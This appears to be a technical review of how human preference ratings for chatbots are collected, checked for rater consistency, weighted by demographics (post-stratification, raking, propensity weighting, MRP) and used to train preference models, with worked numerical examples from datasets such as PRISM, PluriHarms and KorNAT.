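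Checking whether raters repeat their choices is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater. If a developer pays $0.50 for each of 10,000 judgements, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. However, this many repeats gives only a rough measure of each rater's consistency. Someone who would typically repeat 80% of their choices could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeated items.

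### The evidence from two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They ran this check on PRISM and on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that should receive similar scores. They used a program that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists match, up to a maximum of 1. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores.

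| Result | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. Of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies as well as identical prompts. In the others, the rater scored different text and may have had good reason to give different scores. The median of 56.4% is also hard to reconcile with the overall 19.9%. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent. Because PRISM's participants scored up to four replies to each opening message, many of those pairs may be different replies to the same message.

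The PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the two prompts differ in meaning. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other asks about teenagers. A rater who scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher made a sensible distinction, but the first count includes it as an inconsistency.

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and judged what had probably caused the difference.

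| Judgement | Cases | Share | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 56.8% | 36.5 points |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 31.8% | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 | 9.1% | 31.0 points |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 2.3% | 22.0 points |

In one of the measurement artefacts, the participant scored a reply that only repeated their own message 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The only unsettled preference was for a reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection, which received scores of 63 and 85.

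The 57% figure covers only 44 cases of inconsistent scores, a tiny fraction of PRISM's ratings, so it does not show how common non-attitudes are across all ratings. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. They could not for greetings and similar exchanges, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies there as non-attitudes. Some of these may have another explanation, because PRISM displayed replies together and an ordinary greeting may look better beside a poor reply than beside a warmer one.

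The content of the cases also weakens the paper's broader argument that non-attitudes matter most for judgements about values. Only four of the 44 cases involved values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. Apart from the greetings, the non-attitudes all concerned factual questions. The results are good evidence that some scores are meaningless, but a developer could remove the clearest examples by leaving out greetings.

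Three of the PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words. In 281 observations of these pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts that both asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Someone could reasonably find one version more alarming, but the difference in wording doesn't justify a 100-point gap.

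### Inconsistency and lenient harm ratings

The paper's most striking result is that inconsistent raters judged prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of that rater's scores for the same number of randomly chosen prompts

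Raters with lower average ratios tended to give higher average harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. The half with lower ratios gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper also reports a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and classified the prompt by majority vote. Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the classification of 18.6% of prompts.

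The simulation details don't quite support that percentage. Keeping only the more consistent half changed 17 of 150 classifications (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11. Adding the two gives 18.7%, but that combines the effects of two opposite filters. Similarly, the 13.2 points are the gap between the halves, and removing one half would move the average of the whole pool by only about 6.6 points.

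More fundamentally, the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgements. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at every level from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons a score of 90, while another gives 10 to a question about a museum's swords and 90 to a request for help with an attack. The second rater shows better judgement but will usually have a higher ratio. People who condemn whole topics would then appear both consistent and strict, which could produce the reported correlation even if no rater had non-attitudes.

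Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train and compare preference models on the original and filtered data, and they describe the benefit of filtering for a trained model as an open question.

### Whether better noise models are enough

A machine-learning researcher might reply that existing methods can already handle unreliable raters. The Bradley–Terry formula, for instance, can include a reliability number, k, for each rater:

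P(A preferred to B) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B)))

If k is 0, the probability is always 0.5 and that rater's choices have no effect on the scores. Other extensions allow for items that are unusually hard to judge.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different problems need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference is informative as long as the wording stays the same. They add that standard noise models handle errors poorly when the errors lean in one direction, as the lenient harm ratings appeared to do.

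That last point depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio, but their main answer is stronger. If all raters share one set of scores, the model will give a low k both to someone who guesses and to someone with firm but unusual tastes. It could therefore discount a minority's preferences while appearing to remove noise. Repeated items would complement a better model by distinguishing the two people, since only the second would keep giving the same answers.

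### Who is left after filtering

Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the opinions in a pool even when its demographics stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so filtering would probably not remove many more people from one group than another. But in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters would leave a noticeably stricter pool, and a developer who compared only the demographics before and after would miss the change.

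Demographic weights could do little to reverse the change. Li and colleagues found that raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm scores, but the selected demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

Filtering also changes the target population from everyone to people with settled opinions. Pollsters normally report how many people don't know, because that is a finding about the public. Giving less weight to unreliable answers is safer than excluding the people who gave them, since someone may guess when asked about greetings but have firm views on medical advice. A developer who excludes people should report how the results change.

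### Different values or different readings

When two groups disagree about which answers are helpful, they may want different things or understand "helpful" differently, and only the second calls for better instructions. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, which test designers use to find questions that work differently in different groups, can help locate the disagreement.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, define DIF as a difference in how groups answer an item when their members are at the same level of whatever the test measures. Suppose that raters mark each of 20 replies as helpful or not. One reply comforts a worried person but gives no information, and 70% of group 1 call it helpful, compared with 40% of group 2. Group 1 may be more generous overall. To check, an analyst compares raters who called the same number of the other 19 replies helpful.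 If the gap disappears, generosity explains it, but if it remains, the groups judge something about this particular reply differently.

A common version of the test uses logistic regression:

log odds of "helpful" = a + b × S + c × G + d × S × G

Here S is the number of other replies the rater called helpful, and G is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. If c differs from zero and d is zero, the groups differ by the same amount at every level of generosity. If d differs from zero, the gap depends on how generous the raters are. If the gap of 70% to 40% stayed the same among matched raters, c would be about 1.25, so group 1's odds of saying "helpful" would be 3.5 times as high.

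The test shows where the groups differ, but not why. If interviews show that only group 1 counts comfort as help, the question needs clearer wording. If both groups understand "help" as "good for the person" but disagree about what would be good, they have different values.

The comparison also requires anchors, which are items that both groups treat alike. In an example from Wallin and Huang, the true differences between the groups on five items are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If an analyst wrongly chooses the fifth item as the anchor, the differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and one group's general level appears 0.8 higher. Both accounts predict the same answers, so more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

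One solution is to assume that most items work the same way for both groups and choose the explanation in which the median difference is zero. This gives the right answer in the example, but it is risky when every question contains the same ambiguous word. If one group reads "helpful" more loosely, and this raises its willingness to approve of every reply by the same amount, the analysis will attribute the whole difference to generosity.

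In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) applied related methods to 50,000 social media comments rated by 10,000 people. Their model separated how hateful a comment was from how readily each rater gave high hate ratings. For the median Black rater, the odds of giving a higher rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people. For the median white rater, the figure was 0.97. The researchers call this sensitivity rather than bias because there is no agreed correct rating. Black raters might have recognised insults that others missed, or they might have applied a different standard, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

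Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to compare. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) points out that differences may follow language, response style or combinations of traits that no one recorded. Sometimes people merely use a scale differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters gave median harm scores ranging from 2 to 4 but ranked the categories of harm almost identically.

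Another approach is to infer each rater's rules from their labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, did this with 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. They trained a simple, readable model on each person's labels and compared its rules with those of a model trained on experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when a chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions hadn't settled. Groups also differed, with Millennials more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot gently steered the conversation away from claims that the Earth is flat.

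Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity can be hard to separate from differences in values. For example, writing a clear rule about changing the subject requires deciding whether a chatbot has a duty to correct people, which is a question of values.

### Separating items, raters and chance

Inconsistent answers can come from difficult items, from lasting differences between people or from passing distractions. Chew and colleagues represent these sources as separate parts of the labelling error:

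error = item difficulty + rater's lasting tendency + residual

The residual covers whatever changes between occasions, such as tiredness. The version of the model in which people can have their own true answers adds a term for how far a person's interpretation of an item differs from the shared one.

Chew and colleagues tested this model on VariErr, a dataset of sentence pairs (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the estimated variances as shares of the total variance, using a residual variance of about 3.29, the standard value for this type of model.

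| Source of variation | Error means departing from the consensus | Error means later rejecting one's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair | 14% | 0% |
| Rater | 2% | 30% |
| Round of labelling | 1% | Not estimated |
| Residual | 83% | 70% |

A manager using the first column might rewrite difficult items, while one using the second would look at differences between the raters. Most of the variation is residual under both definitions, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any single label.

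The odds that an answer departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous sentence pairs as for other pairs, but the odds that the respondent later rejected their own answer were only 0.68 times as high. People seemed content with their own readings of ambiguous sentences. The ninefold figure is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs partly from the pattern of answers.

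Chew and colleagues also analysed whether people accepted one another's answers. About 21% of the variation came from how strict the judge was, 17% from the sentence pair and 4% from particular combinations of people. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only four raters, and the task was not a preference comparison. The method needs several people to judge the same items, preferably more than once. If each comparison has only one rater and no repeats, a developer can't tell whether an odd answer came from the item, the rater or a moment of carelessness.

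### What averaging can and cannot remove

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items instead of random error. If a single rater's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n raters:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Averaging leaves the real differences between items unchanged and divides the variance of the random error by n. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r) / n), which simplifies to the formula above. If r is 0.3, five raters give

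5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68

If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of ten raters a reliability of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. Reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters, and the typical three judgements per item would give only 0.56. The first few extra raters improve reliability most.

If raters already agree closely, averaging their ratings adds little reliability. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study that compared AI judges with people, the average correlation between pairs of the nine human raters was 0.967. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for their average, which matches the study's reported figure.

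The Spearman–Brown formula treats raters as interchangeable and their errors as independent. It also counts any departure from the average as error, including a sincere difference of opinion. A reliability of 0.3 may therefore mean that raters are careless or that the public is divided, and only asking the same people the same questions again can help distinguish the two.

Averaging does not remove an error that all raters share. Suppose everyone scores long answers 8 points too high on a 100-point scale, and each person's score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging 10 raters reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 6.3 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 2, but the average is still 8 points too high. The shared error can even raise the reliability estimate, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

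The same limitation applies to checking whether two halves of a dataset give the same results. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, reports a split-half reliability of about 0.97. This is strong evidence that similar raters would reproduce the overall result, but the reliability would be just as high if the raters in both halves shared a liking for long answers.

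Two prompts in PluriHarms asked the same technical question about computer security in different words. 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but individual differences largely cancelled out, and the average harm scores were 48 and 49. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65. If they are the same request, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, the wording moved many people in the same direction, and recruiting more raters would measure the gap more precisely without removing it.

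## Weighting a rater pool to match the population

Even reliable answers can give the wrong overall result if they come from the wrong mixture of people. Weighting corrects the mixture afterwards by giving raters from underrepresented groups more influence. The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer sorts raters into groups, looks up each group's share of the target population, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

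weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the rater pool

Suppose that 60% of 1,000 raters have a degree, compared with 35% of the population. Each graduate gets a weight of 35/60, or 0.583, and everyone else gets 65/40, or 1.625. If 70% of the graduates and 45% of the others prefer response A, its support is

unweighted: 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 45 = 60%

weighted: 0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 45 = 53.75%

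The result falls by 6.25 points, which is the 25-point error in the share of graduates multiplied by the 25-point gap between the groups. Weighting therefore changes the result only when the pool's mix of groups differs from the population's and the groups disagree. With a gap of 4 points, the same weights would move the result by 1 point.

Unequal weights also make the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the loss:

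effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= 1,000² / (600 × 0.583² + 400 × 1.625²) ≈ 793

The 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as answers from a simple random sample of 793 people, and the margin of error grows from ±3.0 to ±3.5 points. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's weighting software of that name, point out that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the answers. They are related here, but calculating the margin directly from the two groups gives ±3.4 points, so the formula's error is small.

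A rater's weight depends on who else is in the sample. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) illustrates this with seven CBS polls from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. The polls had identical designs, but the weight for men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each sample happened to contain a different share of men. A developer who discards inconsistent raters therefore needs to recalculate the weights of those who remain. Weights calculated for the whole pool also won't balance the raters on every comparison. If only three people judged a pair and all three have degrees, weighting can't show what people without degrees think of it.

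### Raters and non-raters in the same group

Post-stratification assumes that the 400 non-graduates in the pool answer as non-graduates outside it would. Suppose instead that only 35% of the non-graduates outside the pool prefer A, and that the pool is a tiny part of the population. Real support is then

0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 35 = 47.25%

Weighting has removed about half of the original error, but the weighted estimate still shows a majority for A when most people prefer the other response. The true figure is also outside the margin of error.

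Statisticians call the assumption that failed here ignorability. It means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who would choose A are as likely to be in the pool as those who would choose B. For post-stratification, Gelman describes this as random sampling within each group. Weighting also requires positivity, meaning that everyone in the target population had some chance of taking part. PRISM has no participants living in India, for instance, so it can't be weighted to include opinion there.

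Ignorability is doubtful for ratings of chatbots, because people who sign up to test them may like AI more than others of the same age and education. Such attitudes can affect their judgements. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, while those with a more negative view corrected more labels, including some that were right. Researchers rarely measure these attitudes, according to the paper.

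A developer can't tell from the pool's answers whether the assumption holds, but can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, A loses its majority if support among non-graduates outside the pool is below 39.2%, about 6 points lower than among those inside it. A difference that large is quite plausible, so announcing a majority would be unwise. A small probability sample of non-graduates would test the assumption directly.

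### Raking on two characteristics

Adding characteristics makes ignorability more plausible, but the developer may not know how many people in the population have each combination of them. Gelman faced this problem with a survey of New Yorkers, because the government survey he used for population figures included only about 2,000 city residents a year. That was enough to estimate the share of white women, but not the share of married white women aged 30 to 45 who hadn't finished high school.

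Raking needs only the total for each characteristic. Suppose 45% of the population is under 45, while 700 of the 1,000 raters are. The first step multiplies graduates' weights by 0.583 and the other raters' weights by 1.625, as before. The weighted pool now has the right share of graduates, but raters under 45 make up 668.75 of its total weight of 1,000, instead of 450. The second step multiplies the younger raters' weights by 450/668.75, or 0.673, and the older raters' weights by 550/331.25, or 1.660.

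| Group | Raters | After matching education | After matching age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 45 | 450 | 262.5 | 176.6 |
| Graduates 45 and over | 150 | 87.5 | 145.3 |
| Others under 45 | 250 | 406.3 | 273.4 |
| Others 45 and over | 150 | 243.8 | 404.7 |

After one full cycle, matching age has shifted the education split slightly, so graduates make up 32.2% of the weighted pool instead of 35%. A second cycle brings them to 34.9%, and the process continues until the weights stop changing. The final weights run from 0.42 for younger graduates to 2.60 for older non-graduates, and the effective sample size falls to about 650.

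Suppose the four groups' support for A, in the order of the table, is 72%, 64%, 48% and 40%, which agrees with the earlier figures for graduates and others. Raking gives an estimate of 52.0%, with a margin of about ±3.8 points. Adding the second characteristic moves the estimate closer to the truth in this example, and A no longer has a clear majority.

Raking does not guarantee the right number of people in each combination of age and education, because it preserves the link between the two in the rater pool. This doesn't affect the overall result here, because older raters are 8 points less favourable to A whether or not they have a degree, so only the totals for age and education matter. It would affect the result if older non-graduates had a preference that the separate effects of age and education didn't explain. Sarig and colleagues also advise against using raked weights to estimate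 the opinions of one subgroup, such as young adults, when better population figures exist.

### Estimating each rater's chance of taking part

Inverse-propensity weighting starts from each person's chance of being in the pool, known as the propensity:

weight = 1 / p, where p = the chance of taking part, given the person's characteristics

If the population has 100,000 people, the raters are 600 of the 35,000 graduates (1.71%) and 400 of the 65,000 non-graduates (0.615%). The weights are the inverses of these rates, 58.3 and 162.5. These are the post-stratification weights multiplied by 100, so the two methods give the same result when there is only one characteristic.

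This approach is useful because a regression can use many characteristics at once, including exact ages. A common choice is logistic regression, which models log(p / (1 − p)) as a sum of terms for each characteristic. To fit it, a developer needs individual records from both the pool and a good reference sample. Meta's software combines the two sets of records and estimates p, the chance that a record comes from the pool. The weight is (1 − p) / p, because the reference sample represents the whole population.

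The results depend heavily on the regression. If it estimates someone's chance of taking part as 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, that person's weight will be ten times too large.

### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

When a survey adjusts for many characteristics, most combinations of them contain no respondents. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (Si, Trangucci and colleagues, 2017) describes a telephone survey of 2,002 New Yorkers with eight characteristics to adjust for. These produced 48,000 combinations, or cells, so at least 95% were empty. Survey researchers often merge small cells until each contains enough people, but there may be no principled way to choose which ones to merge.

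Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) predicts the answers in each cell instead of relying only on the people in it. Kennedy and Gelman, in *Know your population and know your model*, set out the steps. The researcher records people's characteristics and answers, finds the number of people in each cell of the population, and fits a multilevel regression that predicts answers from characteristics. The final estimate is

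population estimate = sum of (N_j × θ_j) / sum of N_j

where N_j is the number of people in cell j of the population and θ_j is the predicted average answer there.

The multilevel regression uses partial pooling, which draws estimates for small groups towards what the rest of the data would suggest. Suppose a cell contains four raters who all prefer A, while the regression would otherwise predict 45%. If cells typically differ from such predictions by about 10 points, the prediction counts as much as 25 raters would, and the combined estimate is

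(4 × 100 + 25 × 45) / 29 ≈ 53%

If the cell had 400 raters, their own average would make up 94% of the estimate. Si and colleagues show that this method has roughly the same effect as moving extreme weights towards 1, by an amount that depends on the data.

| Method | Population data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Size of every group or combination | Small groups get large, unstable weights, and empty ones get no estimate |
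| Raking | Total for each characteristic | The combinations can be wrong even when every total is right |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | Individual records from the population or a reference sample | A poor model of participation produces extreme weights |
| MRP | Size of every combination | In cells with few people, the answer depends mostly on the regression |

All four methods still need ignorability. Kennedy and Gelman warn that MRP can't estimate an effect in the general population from a sample of undergraduates if that effect differs between young adults and elderly people.

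No published preference model appears to have been trained with MRP. The closest application is HUMAINE, a method for ranking chatbots that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through their employer, Prolific. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

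Their version of the Bradley–Terry formula gives each of 28 models an overall score and adjusts it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. They then average the adjustments according to population shares:

population score = overall score + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment) / √3

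Dividing by √3 keeps the three combined adjustments on the same scale as a single one. The method uses the shares for each characteristic separately, as raking does, so it isn't full MRP. The paper describes all the shares as census data, although neither country's census includes questions about party politics.

Extending this to a preference model would be harder. Petrova and colleagues had thousands of comparisons to estimate 28 scores, but a preference model has to score responses that nobody has judged. It would need to learn how group differences depend on the text, for example, whether older raters dislike slang or just dislike one chatbot that uses it.

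### Choosing characteristics and limiting the weights

A characteristic is worth weighting on if it affects both who takes part and what they prefer. If it affects only participation, weighting on it makes the estimate less precise without removing any bias. If it affects only preferences, the pool already matches the population on it fairly closely, and the weights will be close to 1. Age, education and gender are often used largely because census figures exist for them.

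Attitudes to AI may be better variables to weight on, but the census doesn't record them. A developer could ask raters a question from a high-quality national poll, such as Pew's on whether they are more concerned or excited about AI, and weight the raters so that their answers match the poll's results. The wording and answer options would have to be identical.

Researchers often cap very large weights, a practice called trimming. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but supplies only 10 of 1,000 raters. Each of those raters gets a weight of 10, and the effective sample size is 550. Capping their weights at 5 raises it to about 845 but reduces the group's share of the weighted sample from 10% to 5.3%. If 20% of the group and 55% of everyone else prefer A, trimming raises the estimated preference for A from 51.5% to 53.2%.

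This trade-off can be worthwhile, because ten people are too few to reliably determine a tenth of the result. But the cap is a judgement call, and Si and colleagues note that different practitioners can produce different weights for the same survey. A developer should therefore choose the cap before seeing which response wins, or report the result with and without it.

### KorNAT's adjustment of Korean survey answers

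Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,174 South Koreans for *KorNAT* to test whether language models' answers to questions about social issues matched public opinion. Each of the 4,000 questions received an average of 219 responses. The survey paid people aged 60 and over more than twice as much per question as people in their 20s and 30s, but they still made up only 11.47% of participants, compared with 19.96% of the population by the researchers' figures. Women and graduates were overrepresented.

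The researchers calculated one weight for age and gender combined, and one each for education, region and income. They multiplied the four weights together, then by a correction for how many people in each age and gender group had answered the question. Unlike raking, this method makes no adjustments when applying one weight disturbs the match achieved by another. In the earlier example, multiplying the education and age weights would leave graduates at 31.7% of the weighted pool instead of 35%, and people under 45 at 41.4% instead of 45%.

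Multiplication can also produce extreme weights. The published tables imply a weight of about 16, before the income and response corrections, for a man over 60 in the Gyeongsang region whose education ended at middle school. A woman in her 20s in Seoul who attended a four-year college gets 0.25, so his answer counts about 64 times as much as hers. The paper's stated error of about 5.5 points per question doesn't account for the precision lost to such differences in weight.

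Despite this, weighting hardly changed the models' scores. A model's main score is the average share of people who chose the same answer as it did. For PaLM-2, the highest-scoring model, this was 0.330 before weighting and 0.331 afterwards. However, the average covers 4,000 questions, so changes on individual questions can cancel out. The best possible score rose from 0.421 to 0.450, which means the most popular answers had a larger share on average after weighting. That could reflect real opinion, or a few heavily weighted people could have dominated the results.

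### Whether demographics predict preferences

Several studies have found differences between demographic groups that are large enough for weighting to matter. In the HUMAINE data, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in the United Kingdom it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of the movement is chance. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so chance probably does not explain why age mattered most. Participants chose their own topics, so the age differences may come partly from what each group talked about.

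Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that when PRISM's participants described an ideal AI system, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness or emotional support. People with a graduate or professional degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. If a pool's share of people with these degrees were 25 points too high, weighting would lower the share of raters asking for truthfulness by about 2.7 points. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and people who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

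Judgements of offensive language also differ between groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that Black raters scored Reddit comments as 0.29 points more offensive than white raters did on a five-point scale, while women and men barely differed. The 262 raters each scored about 50 comments, and the small number of raters limits how far the results generalise.

Other studies found that demographics are poor predictors of how people rate. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people in the training data, but adding an identification number for each person improved them much more. Demographics added almost nothing for new people.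 The improvement for people in the training data came mainly from raters whose unusual combinations of characteristics let the model recognise them individually.

Weighting can still matter when traits are poor predictors of individual answers. If 70% of graduates and 60% of others prefer A, the best guess for everybody is A, whether or not they have a degree. But weighting the earlier pool would lower support for A by 2.5 points. Recorded traits explained only 2% of the variation in PluriHarms, but there could still be sizeable gaps between groups. On an evenly divided choice, a 14-point gap between two groups of equal size explains only 2% of the variation.

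The most recent evidence on individual differences in general is also discouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) trained preference models with one part shared by all raters and a separate part for each rater. Removing the individual parts changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and including them gave no reliable benefit on PRISM. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, their method found it and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can detect strong individual tastes, but it might miss weak ones or those that take a different form.

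This seems to conflict with Orlikowski and colleagues' study, where identification numbers were useful. A likely explanation is that their raters scored texts on a scale, so a model could learn that one person always gives high scores. Such habits don't affect a choice between two responses. Eldagla and colleagues also didn't test demographic groups, and pooling hundreds of people's choices could reveal a difference between groups that is too small to detect in one person's choices.

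Two further studies support the same conclusion. *PRISM-X* invited 530 of PRISM's participants back after two years to compare language models. They preferred a model trained on everyone's PRISM choices to models that received their personal details in a prompt, and training on each person's own choices added little. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters chose between possible actions in everyday scenarios, and all the recorded demographic groups were about equally likely to choose actions that displayed the trait being tested. This result is an average over many scenarios, so groups could still disagree about particular ones in ways that cancel out.

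Together, the studies suggest that demographic weighting usually moves results by a few points. That can reverse the result of a close contest between two chatbots or two answers on a divisive subject, but it rarely matters where most people agree. Weighting is no substitute for recruiting people who are less keen on AI.

### Missing records and privacy

Many developers can't apply these methods to their existing data because, as with InstructGPT, nobody can link the comparisons to the raters' backgrounds. The description of MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, in *ResponseRank* (2025) mentions rich records of expertise, strength of preference and reasons for each choice, but no demographic characteristics. PRISM and Community Alignment are exceptions because both provide extensive information about their participants, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). HUMAINE's votes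 also come with each rater's age, ethnicity and politics, but the groups differ in size. For 15 of the chatbots, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest.

Raters' demographic records can also be wrong. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) used a large dataset that stored demographic details with every label, and some raters had given conflicting answers, such as two age groups. People can move into a new age group or finish a degree during a long project, but the researchers couldn't distinguish these changes from mistakes. They kept each person's most frequent answer and treated ties as "Prefer not to say".

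Most raters seem willing to answer basic demographic questions. Over 95% of the people who rated Reddit comments filled in the demographic questionnaire. Answers to more sensitive questions are harder to get. In KorNAT, 535 participants declined to give their sexual orientation, while 39 identified as LGBTQ+. Weighting on sexual orientation would be guesswork, because nobody knows how many of the 535 belong in each group.

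Detailed records also make raters easier to identify, even without their names. Orlikowski and colleagues' model used unusual combinations of characteristics to recognise individuals. Someone with access to a published dataset could do the same and find out what a particular person thinks about abortion or religion.

Collecting less information reduces the risk. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a model predicted people's ratings of toxic posts about as well from three facts as from their full demographic details: their race, whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, and which kinds of social media they used. A developer could run a pilot to find a similarly short list for chatbot answers, and record age in broad bands instead of years. Keeping only the finished weights would protect raters even more, but then nobody could recalculate the weights for a different population.

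## Training a preference model on weighted data

A developer can use rater weights in training in four ways. The table applies each one to the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, where graduates have a weight of 0.583 and everyone else has 1.625.

| Method | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Copies the comparisons of underrepresented raters, for example so that each non-graduate's comparisons appear three times | Whole copies match the weights only roughly |
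| Resampling | Draws comparisons at random, picking each non-graduate's 2.8 times as often as each graduate's | The model sees some comparisons repeatedly and may never see others |
| Loss weighting | Uses every comparison once but multiplies its penalty by the rater's weight | A few heavily weighted comparisons can make training unsteady |
| Selected panel | Trains only on a group of raters who match the population | Most of the data goes to waste |

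### The weighted loss

In ordinary training, the penalty for a comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. The weighted version is

loss = (1 / W) × sum over all raters of [w_i × (1 / N_i) × sum of rater i's penalties]

where w_i is rater i's weight, N_i is the number of comparisons that rater i made, and W is the sum of all the weights.

Dividing by N_i stops raters who judge more pairs from having more influence. Suppose the 600 graduates judge 30 pairs each and the 400 other raters judge 10 each. Without the division, the graduates' comparisons would have a total weight of 18,000 × 0.583 = 10,500, and the others' would have 4,000 × 1.625 = 6,500. Graduates would then supply 62% of the training signal, although the weights were meant to reduce their share to 35%. Dividing by N_i restores the 35%.

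Dividing each person's weight by the number of comparisons they made gives someone who judged two pairs as much influence as someone of equal weight who judged 50, so a careless click by the first person counts 25 times as much as one by the second. A developer can limit this effect by requiring a minimum number of comparisons. The division is also wrong if the developer wants to match the mix of requests the system receives, because heavy users make more of them.

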